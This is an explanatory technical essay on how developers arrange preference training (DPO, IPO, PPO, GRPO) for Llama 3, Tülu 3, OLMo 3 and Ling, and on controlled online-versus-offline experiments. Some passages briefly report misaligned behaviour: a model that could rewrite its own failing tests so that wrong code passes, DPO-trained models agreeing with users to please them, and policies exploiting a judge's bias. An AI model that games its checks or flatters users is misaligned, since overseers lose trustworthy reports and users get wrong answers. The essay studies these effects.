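Meta trained Llama 3 with $\beta$ set to 0.1, the value CS336 recommends, but used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the course's setting. It also made two changes to the loss.

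The first was to exclude formatting tokens from the DPO loss, including those that mark the start and end of a message. When these tokens counted toward the loss, the model sometimes repeated the end of its response or stopped abruptly. Meta suspected the cause was that the same tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at the same time. CS336 students, by contrast, include the end-of-sequence token in the DPO loss. Llama 3 could presumably learn during SFT when to end a response.

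The other change was an extra term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x).$$

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the loss used in SFT. Adding it counteracts the drop in the chosen response's probability that DPO alone permits. In the earlier example, log-ratios of +2 and −1 gave the same DPO loss as −1 and −4. But the chosen response's log-probability is 3 lower in the second case, so the NLL term makes the loss $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ higher.

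This calculation sums the log-probabilities of all tokens in the response, but many training programs average them instead. With averaging, the difference would be only about 0.002 for a response of 284 tokens, the average length in Meta's preference data. Meta reports the factor of 0.2 but doesn't specify whether it summed or averaged, so anyone copying the setting has to decide how to scale this term.

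Finally, at each stage (reward modeling, SFT and DPO), Meta averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. The text-model section doesn't report how much this helped, but in related experiments with images, Meta found that averaged SFT models consistently beat the best single model from its search over settings.

### Two loops in each round

A round of Llama 3's training contained two feedback loops. In one, a recent model wrote many responses, the reward model selected the best, and Meta used those responses for SFT. In the other, recent models wrote pairs of responses, people compared them, and Meta used the comparisons for DPO.

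| | Rejection sampling for SFT | Human comparisons for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses | Usually the best model from the previous round | Two different recent models |
| Responses per prompt | Typically 10 to 30 | Two, sometimes with an edited third |
| Judge | Reward model | Human annotators |
| What Meta kept | The highest-scoring response | Recent pairs with a clear preference |
| Model that Meta trained on it | The pretrained model | The SFT model from the same round |

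The reward model was trained on human comparisons and selected the responses for SFT, and rejection sampling reused the annotators' prompts. A new comparison could therefore affect the policy directly through DPO and indirectly through the reward model's selection of SFT responses.

The DPO pairs were recent but not strictly on-policy. The best models from earlier rounds generated the responses, and Meta then used DPO to train a new SFT model that had generated none of them. The two responses in a pair also came from different models, so at least one came from a model other than the new policy's closest predecessor. This data is off-policy under the strict definition in *BPO*, though some of it might count as on-policy under the looser definition in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*.

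Each week, Meta updated the group of models that wrote responses for its image experiments. It dropped older comparisons when they differed too much from the current policy's output, for example after a change of pretrained model. To get more on-policy data, it also reused responses that had lost in rejection sampling as rejected examples.

### Where each round started

Section 4.1 of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes SFT as training the pretrained model, and every round included SFT. The reward model also started from the pretrained model. Each new round therefore reused data and judgments from earlier rounds, but did not continue training the previous round's chat model.

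Meta started each RLHF version of Llama 2 from the base model. Anthropic also trained a new policy in each iteration instead of continuing with the last one.

Starting over takes more compute because the developer has to repeat SFT every time. But it lets the developer train the next model without a bad batch of data, whose effects could remain if training continued from the old weights. It also prevents small changes to the weights from building up over six rounds.

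The old model can still influence the new one through the responses it wrote. If it apologizes too often and the reward model doesn't penalize this, its apologies become examples for the next SFT run.

### What Meta changed between rounds

Meta noticed habits of this kind in the early rounds. Its data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, so it wrote rules to remove or change such examples. It also looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and limited their share of the data.

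Other filters measured quality and difficulty. Meta kept an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or a Llama 3 model gave it the highest rating. The two measures often disagreed, but in an internal test, combining them found more of the good examples. Meta also removed near-duplicates, giving preference to examples that were both good and difficult.

As Llama 3 improved, Meta asked annotators to write more complex prompts in areas where the latest model was weak. For tool use, annotators began with single exchanges, then moved on to longer conversations and finally to tasks with several steps. Meta had used a similar progression for Llama 2.

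Meta adjusted the SFT mix in every round to balance results across benchmarks. The final mix was 53% general English, 21% reasoning and tool use, and 15% code, with smaller shares for exam-style questions, other languages and long documents. Meta repeated some of the best sources several times and used less data from others.

In later rounds, Meta also added instructions about tone, style and format when it generated responses for rejection sampling. For languages other than English, it first chose temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1. The temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. High values gave more creative responses but sometimes made the model switch languages for no reason. In the last round, Meta fixed the temperature at 0.6.

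Later rounds used newer responses, but also harder prompts, more annotations and better filters. Comparing the model after round one with the model after round six would therefore measure the combined effect of all these changes.

### When the model's own code didn't help

Meta found that its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot when trained on data generated by a larger, more capable model. But in its first experiments, training the 405-billion-parameter model on data it had generated didn't help and could make it worse.

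Meta checked the model's code by running it. The model first wrote programming problems inspired by random code snippets, then a solution to each one. A parser and other analysis tools checked the code for errors. The model also wrote tests, which Meta ran with the solution. If a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Only conversations that passed every check went into the SFT data.

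Meta generated about one million such conversations. The model got around 20% of the solutions wrong at first but corrected them after receiving feedback. Meta repeated the process over several rounds, using each improved model to generate data for the next round.

The checks showed whether the code ran and passed its tests, which the model's first answer didn't. Without them, SFT would have taught the model to repeat its mistakes along with its correct solutions. But the model wrote the tests itself and could change them after a failure, so a wrong solution could pass a wrong test. Meta gives no scores for these experiments, so we don't know how much the checks improved the final model.

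For other coding data, earlier versions of Llama 3 rated each response for correctness and style, and Meta at first kept only those that passed on both. This made benchmark results worse, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised responses to the hardest prompts until they passed. It didn't use rejection sampling for tool use because it saw no improvement from it on its benchmarks.

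### Why Meta chose DPO over PPO

Llama 2's training ended with PPO, but Llama 3 used DPO. Meta tried PPO and other on-policy algorithms for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following such as IFEval. Meta also wanted a simple procedure and considered complex reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale.

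Part of the compute PPO needs goes to generating new responses throughout training. When Meta trained Llama 2, the way it divided the model among GPUs made generation about 20 times slower. Meta reduced the slowdown by reassembling the weights on each machine before generation. With DPO, Meta could generate all the responses for a round beforehand, on a system set up for that purpose, and then train on the finished dataset. It still got newer responses periodically because it trained in six rounds.

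Meta doesn't publish the scores, settings or computing budgets behind its comparison of DPO and PPO. We know which method worked better for Meta in 2024, but we can't tell whether PPO would have done better with more tuning.

### Were six rounds better than fewer?

Meta's account of post-training doesn't compare six rounds with any other number, or report the text model's scores after each round. We therefore can't tell from it how much the repeated rounds helped, including whether the sixth brought a large improvement or whether Meta could have stopped after the fourth.

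The closest result comes from the image experiments, where human evaluators in every round preferred the model after DPO to the SFT model it started from. This supports including DPO in each round, but it doesn't show that later rounds produced better models than earlier ones, or that new comparisons worked better than the same number of old ones.

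## How other developers arrange preference training

Meta collected new comparisons in each of Llama 3's six rounds, but other developers have published different arrangements. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, trains once on a fixed set of preference pairs and then switches to reinforcement learning. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, repeats SFT and DPO in cycles, much as Meta did. Some developers now go straight from SFT to reinforcement learning and use no preference pairs.

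### A single DPO pass: Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ai2 trained Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The pipeline consists of SFT, one DPO stage and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Ai2 released the data and code as well as the models, so we know more about this pipeline than about Meta's own.

To make the preference pairs, Ai2 generated four responses to each prompt, using four models picked at random from a pool of open and proprietary models. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and Ai2 picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The choice of judge made little difference in a test with 10,000 prompts, where five different judges led to models with average benchmark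 scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

Lambert and colleagues call some preference pairs on-policy, although Ai2's own SFT model wrote only one of the two responses and another model wrote the other. These pairs make up 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, or about 7%. Ai2 included them because adding some of the model's own responses to the mix improved results.

Ai2 then ran DPO for one epoch, or about 2,120 updates of 128 pairs each, which took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The model generated no new responses during training. Ai2 saved memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities beforehand.

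The loss was a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, written $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

If the log-ratio isn't divided by the number of tokens in the response, it can be large just because the response is long. Ai2 set $\beta$ to 5, compared with 0.1 in CS336, but the division makes the effective factor much smaller. It is $5/50 = 0.1$ for a response of 50 tokens and about 0.017 for one of 300.

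Training for more epochs on the same pairs made the model worse. In an early test on UltraFeedback, the SFT model's average score was 55.7. One epoch with the new loss raised it to 57.3, but three epochs with the same settings lowered it to 53.4. Extra epochs therefore don't replace extra rounds, in which the model would train on new responses.

| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
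|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the single DPO pass, though it lowered the model's safety score by six points. For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average from 72.6 to 76.2, and reinforcement learning did not change it.

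### What Ai2 tried and dropped

Ai2 also tested methods that sample during preference training. PPO with a reward model scored slightly lower than DPO on the same prompts. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took four hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. Lambert and colleagues did not tune the reward model and think PPO could do better with more work.

Lambert and colleagues also tried online DPO, with a reward model choosing between two new responses from the current policy. After 200,000 sampled responses to math problems, the model showed little or no improvement on GSM8K and did worse on MATH. Rejection sampling brought only small gains for the compute it required. They found that publicly available judges often failed to pick the best candidate, and that results were much better when the original response stayed among the candidates.

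The reward model may have been the weak point in the online DPO test. When Ai2 replaced it with a program that checks answers, sampling from the current policy did improve the math scores. But that run also used PPO instead of DPO and started from a different version of the model, so we can't be sure that replacing the reward model made the difference.

### OLMo 3: pairs from two other models

A year later, Ai2 kept the same three stages for its Olmo 3 models but stopped relying on the policy's responses for preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, each in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

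For Think, Ai2 collected 200,000 prompts and had two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family answer each one. It always used the 32-billion-parameter model's response as the chosen one and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's as the rejected one. Ai2 assumed that the much larger model gave the better answer and didn't use a judge to compare them. It calls this delta learning, because the training depends more on the difference between the two responses than on how good either one is.

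In an experiment with an early 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 70.3 after SFT. More SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5, probably because those responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with the rejected ones, raised the score to 72.9.

Ai2 also checked whether DPO still helps when reinforcement learning follows. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after adding DPO, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning instead, and 74.1 after adding both. DPO therefore added 2.2 points on top of reinforcement learning, although these figures come from a single run.

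For the Instruct version, Ai2 combined Qwen3 pairs with pairs judged by a GPT model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs of each kind, plus 10,000 from longer conversations. Ai2 had first tried to improve on its older method with a newer judge and newer models, but the results were no better and sometimes worse. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that all the responses had become too good to differ much. They solved the problem by always including a response from a weak model and rejecting the worst response instead of a random one. Meta had dropped near-ties from Llama 3's data.

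Large differences between the two writers can also teach a model things the developer didn't intend. The sycophancy study found that the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to less sycophancy than training only on the Qwen3 pairs.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in experiments with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, datasets gave consistently poor results when one fixed pair of models wrote all the responses. If the same model always writes the chosen response, the policy can learn to recognize that model's style instead of better answers. Using a larger and more varied group of models to write the responses makes this shortcut harder to learn.

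### Repeated SFT and DPO: Ling

Ant Group trained its Ling models in repeated cycles of SFT and DPO. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) covers two of these models, Ling-Lite with 16.8 billion parameters and Ling-Plus with 290 billion. After each cycle, Ant Group used the best model so far to improve both the SFT data and the preference data for the next cycle.

Ant Group started its SFT data with one to two million examples, some written by people and some from public datasets. It then generated new prompts and several candidate responses to each. It ran code against tests, translated the steps of math solutions into Python to check them, and took a majority vote on logic problems. A language model then judged the remaining responses using a checklist.

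The DPO stage had two phases. In the first, Ant Group sampled responses and scored them with a language model and a reward model for qualities such as relevance and harmlessness. The second phase focused on mathematics and code, and Ant Group selected problems for it where the share of correct responses was in a range such as 0.2 to 0.6. It used the response the reward model scored highest as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one.

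As with the Countdown pairs in CS224R, the model's success rate determines how many problems are usable. If a model writes eight responses to a problem, the chance of getting at least one correct and one wrong response is 98% at a success rate of 40%, but only 15% at 2% and 34% at 95%. The model's success rate on each problem changes as it improves, so a developer who wants to keep using problems with intermediate success rates has to sample again.

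Ant Group noticed during these iterations that the model was getting worse at following formatting instructions. The company added another DPO stage, using pairs of responses with the same reasoning but different formatting, and calculated the loss only on the parts that differed. Otherwise, DPO would have made the correct reasoning in the rejected response less likely.

Across seven benchmarks, the average score rose from 62.1 after SFT to 64.6 after DPO and 66.7 after the formatting stage. Much of the first gain came from a Chinese middle-school exam, where the score rose from 59.4 to 70.3, while scores on two difficult math benchmarks fell slightly. Ant Group doesn't publish the number of cycles or the scores after each one, so these figures measure the benefit of the DPO stages but not of repeating them.

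Ant Group also tried enlarging the DPO dataset by sampling more responses to the same prompts at different temperatures, which slightly lowered performance. Ai2 paired the existing responses in UltraFeedback in more ways, increasing the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs, but the average score stayed about the same. Both developers added the extra pairs to a single dataset, so neither experiment tests a second round with responses from a newly trained model. The results do suggest that new prompts are more valuable than more pairs for old ones, and Ai2 found that adding unique prompts improved its results.

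### Reinforcement learning with constant sampling

After DPO, OLMo 3 goes through a training stage in which it continually generates new responses. For the Think version, Ai2 used about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 sampled eight responses to each prompt and removed the prompts that the model answered correctly more than five times.

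During training, many copies of the policy generate groups of responses to the same prompt. A checker or judge scores them, and Ai2 updates the policy with a version of GRPO. If all the responses in a group get the same score, the policy can't learn from them, so Ai2 discards the group and samples another prompt.

The copies receive new weights as soon as these are available, even in the middle of a response, so a newer version of the model may finish a long response that an older version began. The responses are therefore slightly off-policy, but never far behind the current policy. Ai2 reports that this updating method made generation up to four times faster without hurting accuracy.

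Most of the computing power goes into generating responses. In a typical run, each update took about 1,000 seconds, and training took only 125 of those. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 used about five times as much compute for generation as for training, and for the smaller model, about 14 times as much. The responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, far longer than those in an ordinary chat dataset.

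Ai2 first stopped the 32-billion-parameter run after 750 updates and later extended it to 2,300. The score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, a difficult math contest, and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval. Constant sampling can keep improving some skills for a long time, but not all.

Recent reports differ on whether DPO should come first:

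- The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going directly from SFT to reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO. Every training prompt has an answer that a program can check.
- The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists four stages, none of them DPO. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the developer trains twelve specialist models and then combines their abilities in one model through on-policy distillation. In this method, a model writes its own responses and learns from how its teachers would have continued them.
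- *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, because DPO gives the model a good start at much lower cost. The first stage covers general preferences and the second covers research tasks. The second continues from the model trained in the first, but with a different kind of data, so this isn't the same as refreshing the data for one task.

### What answer checkers changed

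When a policy writes new responses at every update, something has to judge them just as often. People are too slow and expensive for this. A reward model is fast enough, but it has to be trained first, and its mistakes can mislead the policy. The Mellum 2 developers give this as their reason for using only checkable tasks.

To check answers to a math problem, a program needs one stored answer, which it can compare with any number of responses. In its experiments for Tülu 3, Ai2 sampled about 100,000 responses to 7,473 GSM8K problems, or roughly 13 per problem. The program extracted the last number from each response and gave a reward of 10 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. Without the program, people would have had to grade all of the roughly 100,000 responses.

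Training with a checker can still require a reward model. When Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with PPO, it initialized PPO's value network from a reward model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 no longer needed a reward model after Ai2 switched to GRPO, which has no value network.

Checking code takes more compute than checking mathematics, because the program has to run. For OLMo 3, Ai2 sent the generated code to a cloud service so that the tests wouldn't hold up training. Some tests needed hundreds of megabytes for a single program. Whatever the task, a checker reduces only the work of judging responses, and the model still has to generate every one.

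### Where preference pairs remain useful

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. For general chat, Ai2 had Qwen3 32B score OLMo 3's responses from 0 to 1 during reinforcement learning, which shows that constant sampling doesn't require a checker. But most of the improvement in chat came earlier, from training on preference pairs with DPO. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's AlpacaEval score rose from 21.8 to 43.3 with DPO, then fell to 40.9 with reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 42.2 to 69.7, then fell to 59.8.

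The judge was still useful in the last stage. When Ai2 trained a model only on instructions that a program could check, the model's instruction-following score rose but its AlpacaEval score fell. Adding chat prompts scored by the judge prevented the drop.

Preference pairs also let a developer control a model's style. Language models used as judges tend to rate long responses higher, and larger models tend to write them, so DPO often makes a model wordy. For OLMo 3 Instruct, Ai2 kept only chat pairs whose responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on some math benchmarks, but the team preferred its shorter answers, and it ended up with better results after reinforcement learning.

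### How close is a student's DPO pass to production?

The published pipelines vary in almost every respect that matters for the comparison between one pass and repeated rounds.

| Pipeline | Who wrote the responses | Judge | How often the data were renewed | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Mostly other models, with the SFT model contributing to about 7% of pairs | GPT-4o | Never | 60.6 to 64.7 |
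| OLMo 3 Think 7B, DPO | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None, the larger model always wins | Never | 70.1 to 72.7 |
| Ling, SFT and DPO | Presumably the best model so far | Language model, reward model and checks | Every cycle, number not published | 62.1 to 66.7 for DPO, including the formatting stage |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B, reinforcement learning after DPO | The current policy or a very recent copy | Checkers, and a language model for chat | Continuously | 72.7 to 74.1 |
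| Mellum 2, reinforcement learning | The current policy | Checkers | Continuously | No preference stage |

The averages cover different benchmarks, so they can't be compared across developers.

These pipelines come from developers who chose to describe them, so we can't tell how common each arrangement is among the strongest models. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous responses. Those models included some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, though Meta had at least described its procedure.

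Ai2 trained both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 for one epoch on fixed preference pairs, as a student in CS336 does. Other models wrote all the responses in the student's dataset, and the same is true of OLMo 3 Think's.

CS336 students use preference pairs that Anthropic published in 2022, while Ai2 built its pairs from current models' responses to prompts it had selected for the skills it wanted to improve. Ai2 also tried many datasets, dataset sizes and learning rates before settling on the final pass, so a single-pass recipe can take dozens of training runs to develop.

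The CS336 supplement also ends with an evaluation after DPO, while Ai2 continues with reinforcement learning on the model's own responses. Stanford's 2026 default project for CS224R is closer to Ai2's approach because it ends with online training. Ling and Llama 3 also follow a different schedule from the CS336 exercise, because their developers rebuilt the preference data between DPO stages.

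## Fixed data against fresh samples in controlled experiments

Meta, Ai2 and Ant Group changed their prompts, judges and training methods along with the source of the responses, so their results can't show what fresh samples contribute. A controlled experiment keeps the labels, the loss and the model the same and changes only the source of the responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* describes a series of such experiments at Google DeepMind in 2024. Policies trained on fresh samples did better, and the researchers tested five possible explanations.

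### One set of labels, two ways to use it

Google DeepMind started from four public datasets of preference pairs. One contains summaries, two are Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the fourth, Chat Arena, contains comparisons of chatbot answers.

Asking people to judge the output of every training run would have cost too much. The researchers instead trained a model with 11 billion parameters on the human verdicts and used it as the gold judge, whose preferences counted as the truth from then on. The gold judge relabeled all the training pairs. Two kinds of training then used the new labels:

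- In offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabeled pairs.
- In online training, a second model with 770 million parameters first learned to predict the labels. The policy then wrote two new responses to each prompt, this second model picked the better one, and the policy learned from the result. The policy wrote new responses for every update, so $s = 1$.

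Both policies could learn about the gold judge's preferences only from the same labels. In a video game, an online learner has an obvious advantage because the game keeps supplying true scores. Here the online policy received only a small model's guesses about what the gold judge would prefer, so it could have done worse than the offline policy.

Reading both responses together made the judges slightly biased toward one position. Online training exploited even a small remaining bias, so the researchers had each judge read every pair in both orders and compared the results.

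### The IPO loss

Both kinds of training used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. It uses the same two log-ratios but gives their difference a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

averaged over all pairs. Google DeepMind's standard setting was $\beta = 0.1$, which makes the target 5. Before the first update, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 25. With the log-ratios from the bread example, +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, the difference is 3 and the loss is 4. A difference of 7 also gives a loss of 4, and the next update would then reduce the difference. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the difference grows.

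The main text of the Google DeepMind paper gives the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix implies $1/(2\beta)$, as does the paper's remark that a larger $\beta$ restrains the policy more. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the loss with $1/(2\beta)$.

Hu and colleagues also describe a weakness that IPO shares with DPO. When the policy equals the reference model, the difference between the log-ratios is zero, and training can almost always lower the loss by moving that difference away from zero. The policy therefore changes even on prompts where the reference model was already as good as possible. Google DeepMind used the same loss for offline and online training, so this weakness affected both.

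### A comparison at equal KL divergence

The online runs used one fixed configuration and lasted 4,000 updates of 32 pairs each, or 128,000 pairs in total. For offline training, the researchers varied the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of updates (up to 20,000) and pooled the results, so the offline method had more chances to produce a good policy.

The gold judge measured each policy's quality by comparing its responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent had trained online with the same judge, so it was close to the best a policy of this size could do.

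The researchers compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Both kinds of training eventually over-optimize, so quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from that model. Comparing the two policies after a fixed number of updates could mean measuring one before its peak and the other after it.

At the same KL divergence, online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training. Its peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets. The lead was clear for summaries and helpfulness, but smaller for harmlessness and Chat Arena. The paper shows the win rates as curves, not in a table.

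This lead is more surprising because the SFT model had learned from both the winning and losing responses in every pair, across all four datasets, so the fixed pairs resembled text that the starting model would write. In a CS336 run, the student's Llama did not learn from the HH responses before DPO, so the mismatch between model and data is probably larger, and fresh samples might bring a larger gain. Google DeepMind didn't test that case.

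### Does online training simply see more?

An online policy changes as it trains, so over 4,000 updates it produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this explains online training's lead, Google DeepMind saved every labeled pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset.

As expected, offline training reproduced the online run when it started from the same weights and used the same pairs in the same order. When even one or two batches were missing, the learning curves soon diverged.

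The researchers then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them, so that it saw the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy but in random order. On most of the datasets, it did little better than a policy trained on the original fixed pairs, so coverage alone couldn't explain the gap. With the IPO loss, performance also depended on the policy seeing each response at about the time it might have written that response itself, although light shuffling did no harm.

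Developers could not use the shuffled dataset to avoid an online run, because they would have to complete one to get the dataset.

### Would better responses close the gap?

Offline training might also suffer from mediocre data. To test this, the researchers used the final online policies, which had high win rates, to generate both responses to every prompt. The gold judge, the best source of labels in the experiment, then labeled the pairs. A new offline policy trained on this data was only slightly better than the SFT model and far worse than the policies that generated the data.

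This contradicts a standard theoretical result that the best offline policy should improve on whichever policy generated the data. The researchers suspect the theory fails because it assumes that every possible response could appear in the dataset.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also rank two responses, placing the one with the higher log-ratio first. Google DeepMind checked whether policies that ranked more accurately also wrote better responses.

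Offline policies agreed with the gold judge on 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs. Online policies agreed on just under 50%, no better than chance, but wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate.

This matters for CS336 students, who use a similar ranking test to choose which version of their model to save. Sampling responses from several saved versions and comparing them would be safer.

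The evidence supported part of this third explanation. The separate judge used in online training ranked responses more accurately than a policy of the same size could, so online training had better labels for new responses than the offline policy could have supplied. The judge became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the judge's training data, which helps explain why online training also over-optimizes.

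The researchers also tracked the probability of the chosen responses in the fixed pairs. It fell in every type of run, and most in offline training. Offline policies often widened the margin between chosen and rejected responses by lowering the probability of both, but lowering that of the rejected response more. The lost probability shifted to responses that were not in the data.

### A simpler loss and larger policies

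Losses such as IPO and DPO lower the probability of the rejected response, which might make them fragile on fixed data. Google DeepMind therefore repeated the comparison with a loss that only trains the model to imitate the preferred response in each pair. Online, this amounts to rejection sampling with two responses per prompt and a new batch for every update.

With the simpler loss, online training still did better, except on Chat Arena, but an offline policy trained on the shuffled online data now did about as well as the online policy. Coverage thus seems to explain much of the gap when a policy only imitates preferred responses, but not when it also learns from rejected ones.

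Last, the researchers tested larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same small judge for online training. The gap between online training and training on the original fixed pairs narrowed slowly, and they couldn't tell whether it would eventually close. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data narrowed much faster on two of the three datasets in this test. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer updates to save compute, so size wasn't the only thing that changed.

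### Chat Arena, the exception

The results on Chat Arena were exceptions to the pattern in several of these tests. Training on the shuffled online data performed nearly as well as online training. When the policy was trained only to imitate the winning responses, fixed data worked about as well as fresh samples, and slightly better at high KL divergence. Online and offline training also performed similarly with 3-billion-parameter policies under the IPO loss.

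Google DeepMind suggests that imitating the preferred answers may be enough for this dataset. A likely reason is that those in Chat Arena were already close to what the SFT model usually wrote, but the researchers didn't measure this.

### Pairs that did help offline training

Google DeepMind also built fixed datasets from different combinations of writers. The prompts stayed the same and the gold judge labeled every pair.

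| Who wrote the two responses | Close to the SFT model? | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| The original datasets' writers | Both, because SFT used these responses | Hard to beat |
| The SFT model and an online policy after 800 updates | One of them | About as good, with the better of the two depending on the dataset |
| Online policies after 800 and after 4,000 updates | Neither | Clearly worse |
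| Two samples from the online policy after 4,000 updates | Neither | Only slightly better than the SFT model |

The two responses differ more in quality in the third row than in the fourth, but this brought no clear benefit. Including at least one response that the starting model might plausibly have written did help. Such a pair supports a useful first step away from the SFT model, much like the first updates of an online run.

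After that step, the pairs match the policy less well. Google DeepMind concludes that offline training on a dataset the developer keeps renewing is in effect online training. This conclusion favors training in rounds, although none of the experiments tested two or three rounds of offline training.

OLMo 3 Think doesn't fit the pattern, because Ai2 improved it with DPO on pairs in which two Qwen3 models wrote both responses. Ai2 used a different loss and far larger models, and measured benchmark scores instead of win rates at equal KL divergence. Any of these could explain the difference, but the result is at least a reason not to treat closeness to the starting model as a strict requirement.

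### Weak points in the design

The equal-KL comparison doesn't account for the cost of online training, which requires a separate judge and two new responses from the policy for every training pair. Google DeepMind chose not to make computing power a main factor. A developer with a fixed budget could spend the money saved by offline training on more labels or a larger model, and the experiment doesn't show which would give the better result.

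The use of a simulated judge may also have favored online training. The gold judge and the smaller training judge both came from the T5 model family, and the gold judge's verdicts were more consistent than those of a group of human raters. It may be easier to train a small model to imitate a larger one from the same family than to predict human preferences. If so, the online policy received better feedback than it would in practice.

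The policies were also T5 models, a family already several years old in 2024, and their SFT examples were at most 128 tokens long. All the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how either policy handles new prompts. The researchers say that state-of-the-art models might change the conclusion to some extent.

In a later test of online DPO on a newer model, Tülu 3, Ai2 found no benefit from fresh samples, possibly because the reward model was weak. Fresh samples may help only when the reward model can reliably tell better responses from worse ones.

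### When fresh samples matter

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, also from 2024, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues studied when on-policy sampling helps. They varied how likely the starting model was to write the best responses and how well the preference data covered what that model writes.

They could control both in a set of artificial tasks where the true reward depended only on the length of the response:

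- In Min Length, shorter was always better. The starting model rarely wrote very short responses, so the policy had to move far from it.
- In Mode Length, the best response was of average length, 203 tokens. The starting model already wrote many such responses.
- Skew Length had the same goal as Min Length, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to short random lengths. The data then no longer resembled the starting model's own output.

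They trained policies with PPO, updating on 64 responses at a time and sampling between 64 and 256 responses before each renewal, so $s$ ranged from 1 to 4. Fresher samples led to faster progress in Min Length and Skew Length, but the interval made almost no difference in Mode Length.

PPO did about as well when it reused each response for eight updates as when it used each for only one, probably because it ignores responses that have become too unlikely under the current policy. A method that only imitated the best responses improved with two updates per response but got worse with many more.

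Tajwar and colleagues also compared DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on pairs from the current policy, using a reward model as the judge. In Mode Length, the two performed similarly. The other two tasks gave these results:

| Method | Min Length: final length in tokens | Min Length: hours | Skew Length: final length in tokens | Skew Length: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
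| DPO on fresh pairs | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 4.84 | 15.8 | 7.26 |

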